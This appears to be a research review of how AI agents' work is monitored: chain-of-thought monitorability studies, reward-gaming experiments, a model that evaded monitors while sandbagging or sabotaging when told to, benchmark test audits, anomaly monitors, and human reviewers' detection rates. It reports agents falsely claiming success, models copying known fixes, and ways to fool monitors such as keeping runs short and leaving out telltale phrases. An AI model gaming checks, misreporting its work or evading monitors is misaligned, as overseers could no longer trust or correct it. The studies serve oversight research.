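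Bürger and colleagues accept those results but object that "necessary" is ambiguous. A model may need its chain of thought to complete a task without needing it for the part that the monitor is meant to detect. They distinguish four levels and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that must detect whether a patient's age affected the diagnosis. The levels refer to forward passes, which are single runs of the network that each produce one word or piece of a word.

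| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without writing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must first convert the laboratory values, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | Processing the factor being monitored | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning, and the model can't add its effect at the end |
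| 3.*m* | At least *m* consecutive passes spent mainly on that factor | The model has to work through the implications of the patient's age at length |

Each level includes the requirements of the ones before it. Even at the last level, the model does not have to mention age, because the text it produces during those passes could be about something else.

To test the lower levels, the researchers removed one fact at a time from a patient's record and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. Then the fact must have influenced at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%. If the chain of thought presents the fact as influential in only 2% of correct answers, the model scores 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the chains of thought present the fact as influential at least as often as this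 minimum.

To reach level 1, the researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the chain could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

The failures persisted in two sets of medical cases. In the first, on thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. In the second, which had 48 possible diagnoses, they often failed to acknowledge the influence of the patient's age or sex. Another language model read the chains, and it agreed with human labels at least 93% of the time on a sample from each of the study's three hard datasets.

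A further experiment tested whether the model was taking these facts into account only at the end. The researchers took reasoning chains written without the fact, stopped each one where the answer had settled, then inserted the fact and asked for an immediate answer. The patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of their influence must have passed through the reasoning, so these failures belong at level 2.

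These results count against the idea that difficulty alone makes reasoning transparent, but they are not examples of missed misbehaviour. Nobody told the model to ignore the patient's sex, and considering it may be medically appropriate. The closest parallel in misbehaviour would be an agent that slightly favours one supplier throughout its assessment of bids. The study also covered only small models, with up to 31 billion parameters. Because the score does not penalise false alarms, a model could get a perfect score by listing every fact as influential.

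The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues were probably testing level 3, and they hypothesize that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model must devote a long enough stretch of it to the property in question. Both sides would predict that an agent planning an elaborate fraud has to write down much of the plan. Their disagreement matters when a deviation is a small part of a hard task. For example, an agent may need pages of reasoning to clean up a database but could decide to delete the billing records too without writing down any reasoning.

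### When training rewards the wrong thing

The argument that training leaves the chain of thought honest holds only if the reward matches the instructions. The two often differ because nobody can check everything about a complicated task. Yan and Hewitt studied what happens when a reward favours the wrong behaviour.

The researchers gave three models three tasks: keeping an answer under a word limit, scoring two responses that people had liked equally, and writing a correct program. They trained one copy of each model on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a flawed reward. The flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded the limit in the first task, higher scores for responses by Google's Gemini than for those by Anthropic's Claude in the second, and programs that passed some tests but not all in the third.

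On average, the copies trained on the flawed rewards learned to do what those rewards favoured in 87% of cases, compared with 5% for the other copies. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought but not the output caught only 18% of the violations.

Yan and Hewitt then tried to make the reasoning more revealing. They had another model compare high-reward and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. Then they trained the original model again, adding this description to the prompt in half of the attempts. The table gives averages over the three models.

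| Task | Violations after training on the flawed reward | g-mean² | g-mean² with the added description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Comparing responses | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Programming | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In the word-limit task, models wrote up to three times as much as the limit allowed, even though they had reasoned in their chains of thought about how to stay within it. Training had rewarded this result, but an investigator might mistake it for a slip because the output doesn't match the stated plan.

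Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised the average score by only 0.09. Luna caught no more violations when models compared responses, because a preference for Gemini hardly ever appeared in the models' reasoning. Adding the descriptions raised the monitor's detection rate from 18% to 85%, and one model's reasoning on the programming task now included "We need to produce buggy solution". But the monitor also raised more false alarms, and the models still broke their instructions 79% of the time. A developer who had such a description would do better to correct the reward.

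These rewards were wrong more consistently than most real ones are likely to be. A flaw that affected one task in a hundred might have a much smaller effect. The monitor also could not see the output, and a program that counts words would have caught every violation of the word limit. The experiment still shows that a chain of thought can become misleading even if no one rewards or punishes its contents.

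### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues reported that monitorability did not seem to decline as models improved. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, it rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in the middle of one run. They cautioned that two runs were not enough to settle the question.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as saying that Astra's monitorability score was "significantly lower" across most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context. Shorter reasoning therefore can't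 fully explain the decrease.

The company also said that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought, according to Davies and Bearman. If so, the argument from necessity applies to fewer deviations by Astra than by earlier models. Other companies' models may be changing in the same way. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it said the reasoning was still legible and informative.

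When Astra was instructed to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors failed to catch it sandbagging and sometimes failed to catch sabotage. These are the most worrying results, but they don't show that Astra tries to avoid detection without being asked. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's chains of thought, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

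OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring only if the flags are equally reliable for both models. If they depended on incriminating statements in the chain of thought, a model that wrote fewer such statements would get fewer flags even if it misbehaved just as often. To check for this, OpenAI would need evidence from outside the chain of thought, such as a record of what the model did to the files.

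## Experiments on automatic checks of outputs and actions

Output checks work just as well when the chain of thought becomes less revealing, but they need a reference to compare the output against. For the main automatic checks, this is the format a tool accepts, a specification, the usual course of successful runs, or a second model's assessment.

### Format and tool errors

The simplest check tests whether a command is well formed. An agent uses a tool by sending it named arguments, such as a city and a date, and the tool's schema lists which arguments it accepts. If the agent sends "duration" where the schema requires "duration_minutes", the tool returns an error. A program can count such errors without any information about the task.

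*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% of them to data that did not fit the required schema. The sample included only problems that developers had reported or fixed, so it probably underrepresents errors with no visible symptom.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested whether a monitoring program could use such errors to stop an agent before it gave a wrong answer. The agents handled requests about weather, calendars and medical records using simulated tools. The monitor had three layers. The first stopped the agent at its second schema or tool error. The second recorded expressions of uncertainty but took no action. The third stopped the agent if its answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

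When a monitor stops an agent, the answer the agent would have given is unknown. Gurram therefore ran the same 600 tasks without the monitor, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and measured precision as the share of stopped tasks that the agent got wrong in the unmonitored run. The agent got 56% of all the tasks wrong, so stopping tasks at random would give a precision of about 0.56.

The first layer stopped 139 tasks with a precision of 0.85, much better than random. The third stopped 62 with a precision of only 0.24, so most of the answers it blocked were correct. This was partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

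Any monitor that stops an agent will prevent some wrong answers, even if it picks tasks at random. Together, the two layers stopped a third of the tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Stopping as many tasks at random would have reduced it to 37.1%, so the selection of tasks accounted for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points.

Even this small advantage depends on how Gurram decided which answers were wrong. The figures above come from a crude rule that accepted any answer containing certain words from a description of the task. Gurram later compared the answers with what the tools should have returned, which was possible for 475 tasks, and found that 70% were wrong. The monitor had stopped 186 of these tasks, and the agent was wrong on 100 of those, a precision of 0.54. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of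 the shortfall may be chance, since two identical runs of this agent disagree on about 15% of the labels. But the better measurement gives no reason to think that the monitor as a whole picks out wrong answers.

The test also caused many of the errors that the first layer counted by not showing the agents the tools' schemas. When Gurram gave the agents the schemas, malformed calls largely disappeared and the first layer stopped only 2.7% of runs.

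A well-formed call can still be wrong. In another experiment, Gurram imitated a slip by intercepting an agent's first call and replacing one argument with a wrong value that the tool would accept, such as Manchester instead of London. The first layer stopped 3.2% of these runs and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the change, so it could not detect the wrong value. The agents rarely recovered on their own. In runs where every call went through without an error message, the change raised their error rate from 26% to 71%.

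### Tests against a specification

A check can detect a wrong city only by comparing it with the city the user asked for. Gurram wrote a validator that uses each request to determine which tools the agent should call, what arguments it should pass, and which values belong in the answer. Because the tools are simulated, the validator can recompute the correct values.

The benchmark came with a list of the correct calls for each task, but for 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could check (38%), this list contradicted the request. Often the program that generated the tasks had picked one value at random for the request and another for the list. If Gurram had relied on these lists, the agents' measured accuracy would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

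Tests that people write can have the same problem. SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from open-source projects. Each task consists of a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The agent changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests taken from the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI released a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

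OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4%. OpenAI had chosen problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole set is likely to be lower. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the set would have serious flaws despite the earlier review by three experts.

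#### Sound work rejected

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the original programmer had written but the task description didn't mention. A correct solution that used another name would therefore fail.

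In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One original fix dealt with three bugs in a mathematical function, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Both tests depend on knowledge their author already had, of a particular solution and of all three bugs. The agent lacked this knowledge and could not have got it from the task, so its work failed the tests.

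A model has almost no way to pass a test that requires something the task description doesn't clearly ask for, unless it saw the original fix in its training data. OpenAI describes one such task, whose tests required a parameter called "edit_only". In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter at around that time. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A bad test can therefore fail a solution that is as good as a passing one, only because the model that wrote it didn't know the original fix.

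#### Faulty work passed

The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it could reveal little about tests that are too easy. OpenAI's later audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found some tests that were too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

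Some of these tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This was the largest difference between the two reviews. The agents, like people, may find a missing test harder to notice than a wrong one. Nobody closely examined the tasks that the filter had passed, so they may include more weak tests.

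An independent audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't count tasks with weak tests.

Agents can also pass good tests without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied the solution from the project's history. Tests can't detect this, because the copied code works. If the agent's instructions forbid looking up the answer, the copying is a deliberate deviation, and only a record of which files the agent opened would expose it.

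### Behavioural statistics

Many tasks have no tests, but a developer can still collect records of successful runs and look for runs that differ from them. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer and tested it on 361 tasks. Their main agent used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus model and completed 290 of the tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures, it ended by claiming success, and it never used the command for reporting failure.

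At each step, CURA measures things such as how much text the agent produces, how long the step takes, and how much the next screen differs from what usually follows in successful runs. It also searches the agent's reasoning for phrases like "going in circles", so it isn't purely an output check. It combines these signals into a risk score *S* for the step and keeps a running total *W*:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

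An ordinary step scores close to zero, so the total falls back. Several unusual steps in a row push the total up, and CURA raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. The researchers used only successful runs to set the threshold, choosing it so that the false alarm rate would very probably stay below 10%.

CURA flagged 42% of the failures with a false alarm rate of 6.6%, and half of these alarms came at least 31 steps before the run ended. It raised about 30 genuine alarms and 19 false ones, a precision of 0.61. Random alarms would have had a precision of only 0.20, because the agent rarely failed. A simpler alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% of the failures at almost the same false alarm rate. Much of CURA's success may therefore come from failed runs tending to be long.

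#### Looping and confabulating

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues gave the same tasks to a much smaller agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which failed by looping. It returned to the same screens, repeated its actions and sometimes wrote exactly the same thought twice in a row. The Qwen agent instead confabulated, meaning that it reported a success it had not achieved, and its records showed no obvious problems.

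| | Qwen agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 290 of 361 | 113 of 361 |
| Actions taken in all tasks | 6,883 | 19,128 |
| False claims of success | 64 | 118 |
| Times it declared failure | 0 | 142 |

For each signal, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen failed run would score higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. For the small agent, returning to earlier screens scored 0.77 and repeating actions scored 0.75. For the Qwen agent, signs of repetition were not among the best predictors. The best was the amount of text, which scored 0.80 for the Qwen agent and 0.82 for the small agent.

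The way of combining the signals did not carry over from one agent to the other. Adding the measure of unexpected screens improved predictions for the Qwen agent but worsened them for the small agent. When the researchers kept the Qwen agent but had Claude Opus 5 write its plans, the false alarm rate at the old threshold tripled. A company would need to recalibrate such a monitor whenever it updated any part of its agent.

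CURA was best at detecting failures that involved a long struggle. It flagged 61% of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none of the five failures in the word processor and the media player. The failures it missed usually ended quickly with a confident claim of success.

One failure was a clear premise error. The agent had to edit a document, based its plan on wrong assumptions about the required style, and carried the plan out correctly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When the researchers gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. One case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it fits the argument from human error.

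These results also do not show that CURA would catch deliberate deviations, because none of the agents was trying to evade it. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues warn that an agent trying to evade CURA could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases.

### A second model as judge

A second model can judge work that has no tests and whose record looks normal, but it may miss the same errors the agent does. The earlier calculation of this effect used invented numbers, but several studies have measured how often models make the same errors.

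*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It counted only the questions that both models got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
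| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement on Helm is one in three because each question has three wrong answers. It is lower on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine.

Choosing a judge from a different company would reduce this overlap only slightly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

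Larger groups of models can also choose the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had got wrong, each with nine possible wrong answers. If the models had guessed at random among these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of these cases may be errors in the answer key, in which case measurements like these overstate how often models share false beliefs.

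*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote.

All of this concerns models answering questions, and a model might notice an error in someone else's work that it would have made itself. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that similarity affects judging too. The researchers first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An older measure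 therefore counts only agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The researchers' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

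Nine judge models then graded other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama answered 51% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. The bias was generally stronger in small judges.

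### Giving the check its own facts

Shared errors matter less if a check can use something the agent did not have, such as a different model, a tool or a retrieved document. The evidence for this is better for tools and documents than for different models.

In a group of different models, at least one often gives the right answer. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. But voting couldn't show which model was right, so the extra correct answers were of no use without some other way to check them.

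Having a stronger model step in after an alarm can help an agent complete more tasks. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues reran 70 of the Qwen agent's failed runs. Whenever CURA raised an alarm, Claude Opus 5 inspected the run and either corrected the agent or made it plan again. The agent then completed 23 of the 70 tasks, although 13 of these successes may just reflect luck on a second attempt. They also reran 46 successful runs that had set off false alarms, and 8 of these failed the second time. Overall, completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. Because Claude Opus 5 was more capable than the agent, the experiment doesn't show that a model is a good judge merely because it is different from the agent.

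Gurram's experiment with altered arguments gives a better idea of how useful correct facts are. It compared 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the alteration and one without, and scored each pair in several ways.

| How the answers were scored | Errors without the alteration | Errors with it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator with the correct tool outputs | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
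| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |

The judges had only a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether the temperature in an answer was Mumbai's. Three human annotators had the same difficulty when they labelled 100 answers using these descriptions. The validator disagreed with their majority label on 18 of the 85 answers it could check. The correct tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of these 18 cases and the annotators in none.

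The comparison favours the validator because a run counts as wrong if the agent never corrects the altered argument. However, a user who asks about London and gets the weather in Manchester would also call that an error. A more serious limitation is that, because the tools were simulated, Gurram could recompute every correct value, which a real company can seldom do. The validator also does not check the request itself, so if a user asks about the wrong patient, it will approve a correct lookup of that patient.

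Documents can help in the same way, as they did for the judges in the earlier study by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, but the information has to be relevant to the error. When Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues showed a model a single screenshot and asked whether it looked as expected, its answers predicted failure no better than chance.

A more useful check ran before the Qwen agent started work. A separate copy of the same model inspected the computer, for example by reading files and listing the open windows, to find out whether the task was possible. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. The check probably succeeded because the copy inspected the computer first. A difference in training can't explain the result, since the same model did both the checking and the work.

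Adding this check also had a drawback. On the seven impossible tasks that it let through, the agent always ended by claiming success. In four of them, the agent had written in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but it carried on because it was instructed not to question the earlier verdict.

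## Experiments on human reviewers of AI work

A human reviewer may have information that is unavailable to both the agent and its automatic checks. For example, an administrator may remember that "orders_2" went live in the spring. Researchers measure how many errors reviewers notice by planting known errors in some of the work and leaving the rest correct. The most useful experiments include several kinds of error and report a detection rate for each.

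### Errors planted in AI reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw a picture and description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour shown was acceptable, and the model's chain of thought. The researchers left some chains sound and altered others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

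The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which people missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher.

| Planted error | Said there was an error | Missed it and relied on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

People caught two thirds of the invented details, which are a kind of false premise. But they could check these details against the picture and description in front of them. The experiment didn't measure how often people would catch a premise like "orders_2 holds test data", where the relevant facts are somewhere else.

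People caught only about two in five missing steps. They may have noticed more, because someone who noticed a gap might not have called it "a factual or logical error". Park and colleagues also suggest that some readers thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. People who missed an error of any kind agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

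Six AI models that did the same task were also worst at finding missing steps. They caught 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A model reviewer added to a human one may therefore overlook the same omissions.

The participants were not experts, and they were judging moral questions on which people often disagree. The researchers also planted no deliberate deviations. The results suggest which honest errors are relatively hard to notice, but specialists' detection rates could be quite different.

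### Spreadsheets and program code

People inspected spreadsheets and program code for errors long before AI agents began to write them. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii sorts spreadsheet errors into three kinds. Mechanical errors are slips such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong methods, or formulas that express the method wrongly. Omissions are things the spreadsheet needs but leaves out.

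Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63%. Panko (2000) reports in *Spreadsheet Errors* that the rate depends heavily on the kind of error. Inspectors catch close to 90% of mechanical errors (typing and pointing) in short formulas, but far fewer logic errors, omissions, and mechanical errors in long formulas. Long formulas take more work to compare with what they were meant to do.

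How well proofreaders detect errors also depends on what they can compare the text against. They catch nearly 90% of misspellings that produce a non-word, but about 70% of those that produce another real word. Readers can recognize "tabel" as wrong from the word alone, but they have to follow the sentence to notice "form" in place of "from".

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), a later review, gives an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants. People working alone to inspect program code found only 20% to 40% of the errors. Averages like these hide large differences between errors. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 60% found even the simplest errors, and fewer than 10% found the three hardest. These detection rates don't show how often inspectors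 flagged correct cells.

Panko describes the detection rate for omissions as very low, without giving a percentage. One of his experiments shows why they are hard to see. Participants had to work out the cost of building a wall, given that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, and many left out one of these numbers. A formula that multiplies three days by eight hours by the hourly wage looks reasonable, and an inspector would have to go back to the instructions to notice that it leaves out the second worker's wages.

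Omissions made up 53% of the errors in that experiment, a share Panko attributes to the wording of the task, and 31% in another, so they are common as well as hard to find. The spreadsheet experiments and the study by Park and colleagues had very different participants and materials, so their similar results on omissions are fairly strong evidence that human reviewers are bad at noticing them.

Many spreadsheet users only check whether the results look reasonable. Panko regards this as no substitute for inspecting the formulas, because people are poor at judging whether a number is right. This makes mistakes in particular harder to catch, since people tend to discover their own mistakes by noticing an odd result.

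### Reviewers who adopt the system's answer

The inspectors in these experiments had no recommendation to follow, but someone reviewing AI work usually sees the system's answer before reaching their own, and may then judge the evidence by it. The tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contradictory information is called automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation.

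The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

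Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The rates were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

These radiologists had a good reference, since they could see the mammogram and knew how to read one, but many of them evidently gave it less weight than the suggestion. This problem differs from a shared blind spot in that a reviewer may have everything needed to catch an error and still miss it because the system has already offered an answer. The experiment can't show whether this happens more with some kinds of error than others, because the planted errors were all wrong ratings.

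It also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that did measure their accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly. Deferring to a system that is usually right can therefore improve a reviewer's overall accuracy while making the reviewer nearly unable to catch the system's errors.

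The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, so reviewers may be more likely to miss premise errors. A reviewer has to open the database to check whether "orders_2" holds live data, whereas a mistyped name may be visible in the log.

Training seems to reduce automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulated breast-imaging study with 20 residents, found that the odds of automation bias among the more highly trained were about a tenth of those among the others. With so few participants, the size of this effect is very uncertain. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

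Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing when they should act. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes this error, failing to act because the system gave no prompt, from following wrong advice. An administrator who reads an agent's summary and investigates only the problems it mentions risks making this error. For example, if the agent forgot to make a backup, the summary probably won't mention that the backup is missing.

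### Convincing wrong answers

The radiologists deferred to a rating that came with no argument. A language model can also give arguments for its answer, and some researchers worry that training makes its wrong answers more convincing. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters sometimes mistake a convincing answer for a correct one, this process may reward convincing errors.

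Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models of about 7 billion parameters. They hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of the reviewers knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

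The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted as correct.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that earlier judges had believed | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

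Counting each accepted error as a miss, the detection rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52% after RLHF. For the passages, reviewers chose between two possible answers, and after RLHF they did worse than chance on the wrong ones. The training barely improved the models' accuracy. The reviewers were not trying less hard, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before.

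Wen and colleagues don't separate the errors by kind, but their examples suggest how RLHF changed them. Before RLHF, a model might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics or selective quotations. Reviewers could detect these only by checking them against the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words), too long to read carefully in the three minutes they had.

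In the programming task, the training reward closely resembled the way reviewers checked programs. Reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The resulting programs often passed every test a reviewer wrote but were still wrong. They were also harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their tests.

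#### Whether ordinary training does this

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the training part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model received no passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

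Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for one of the two passage settings with a newer model and the full text. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened text, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still disappeared. They did not retest the other two settings or repeat the experiment with human reviewers.

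This flaw considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about reviewers less, since they did accept more wrong outputs from the retrained models, whatever the reason. If anything, the flaw makes the result more relevant to premise errors, because it shows what can happen when neither the model nor the person or system rewarding it has access to the facts.

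More recent experiments suggest that presentation alone can affect reviewers. Park and colleagues reworded chains of thought to sound hesitant, neutral or confident. People reported errors in 50% of the hesitant chains, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. These averages appear to include chains without errors, so some of the decrease may be fewer false alarms. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

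### Reviewers who already know the problem

Reviewers should be harder to mislead if they have worked on the same problem themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computers for experiments. Members of the team that wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

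The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken software environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Most of the faults were mistakes in Reason's sense, because the agents had competently carried out poor plans. One agent tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent based its conclusions on a few personality traits that seemed hand-picked. Testing the code would not have revealed either problem. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which a program could have caught.

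But it isn't clear that the reviewers noticed these faults because they knew the problem. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same objections, and it didn't recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds of revision. The human experts differed from the AI reviewer mainly in how they weighed the objections. They treated the choice of data and the unsupported conclusions as decisive, whereas the AI reviews listed these among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats but didn't change their approach. They also gave too much weight to another AI review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

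So the experts' knowledge may have helped them more in judging which errors mattered than in finding them. That judgment is still valuable, because a reviewer who lists a fatal flaw among 30 suggestions may not prevent any harm.

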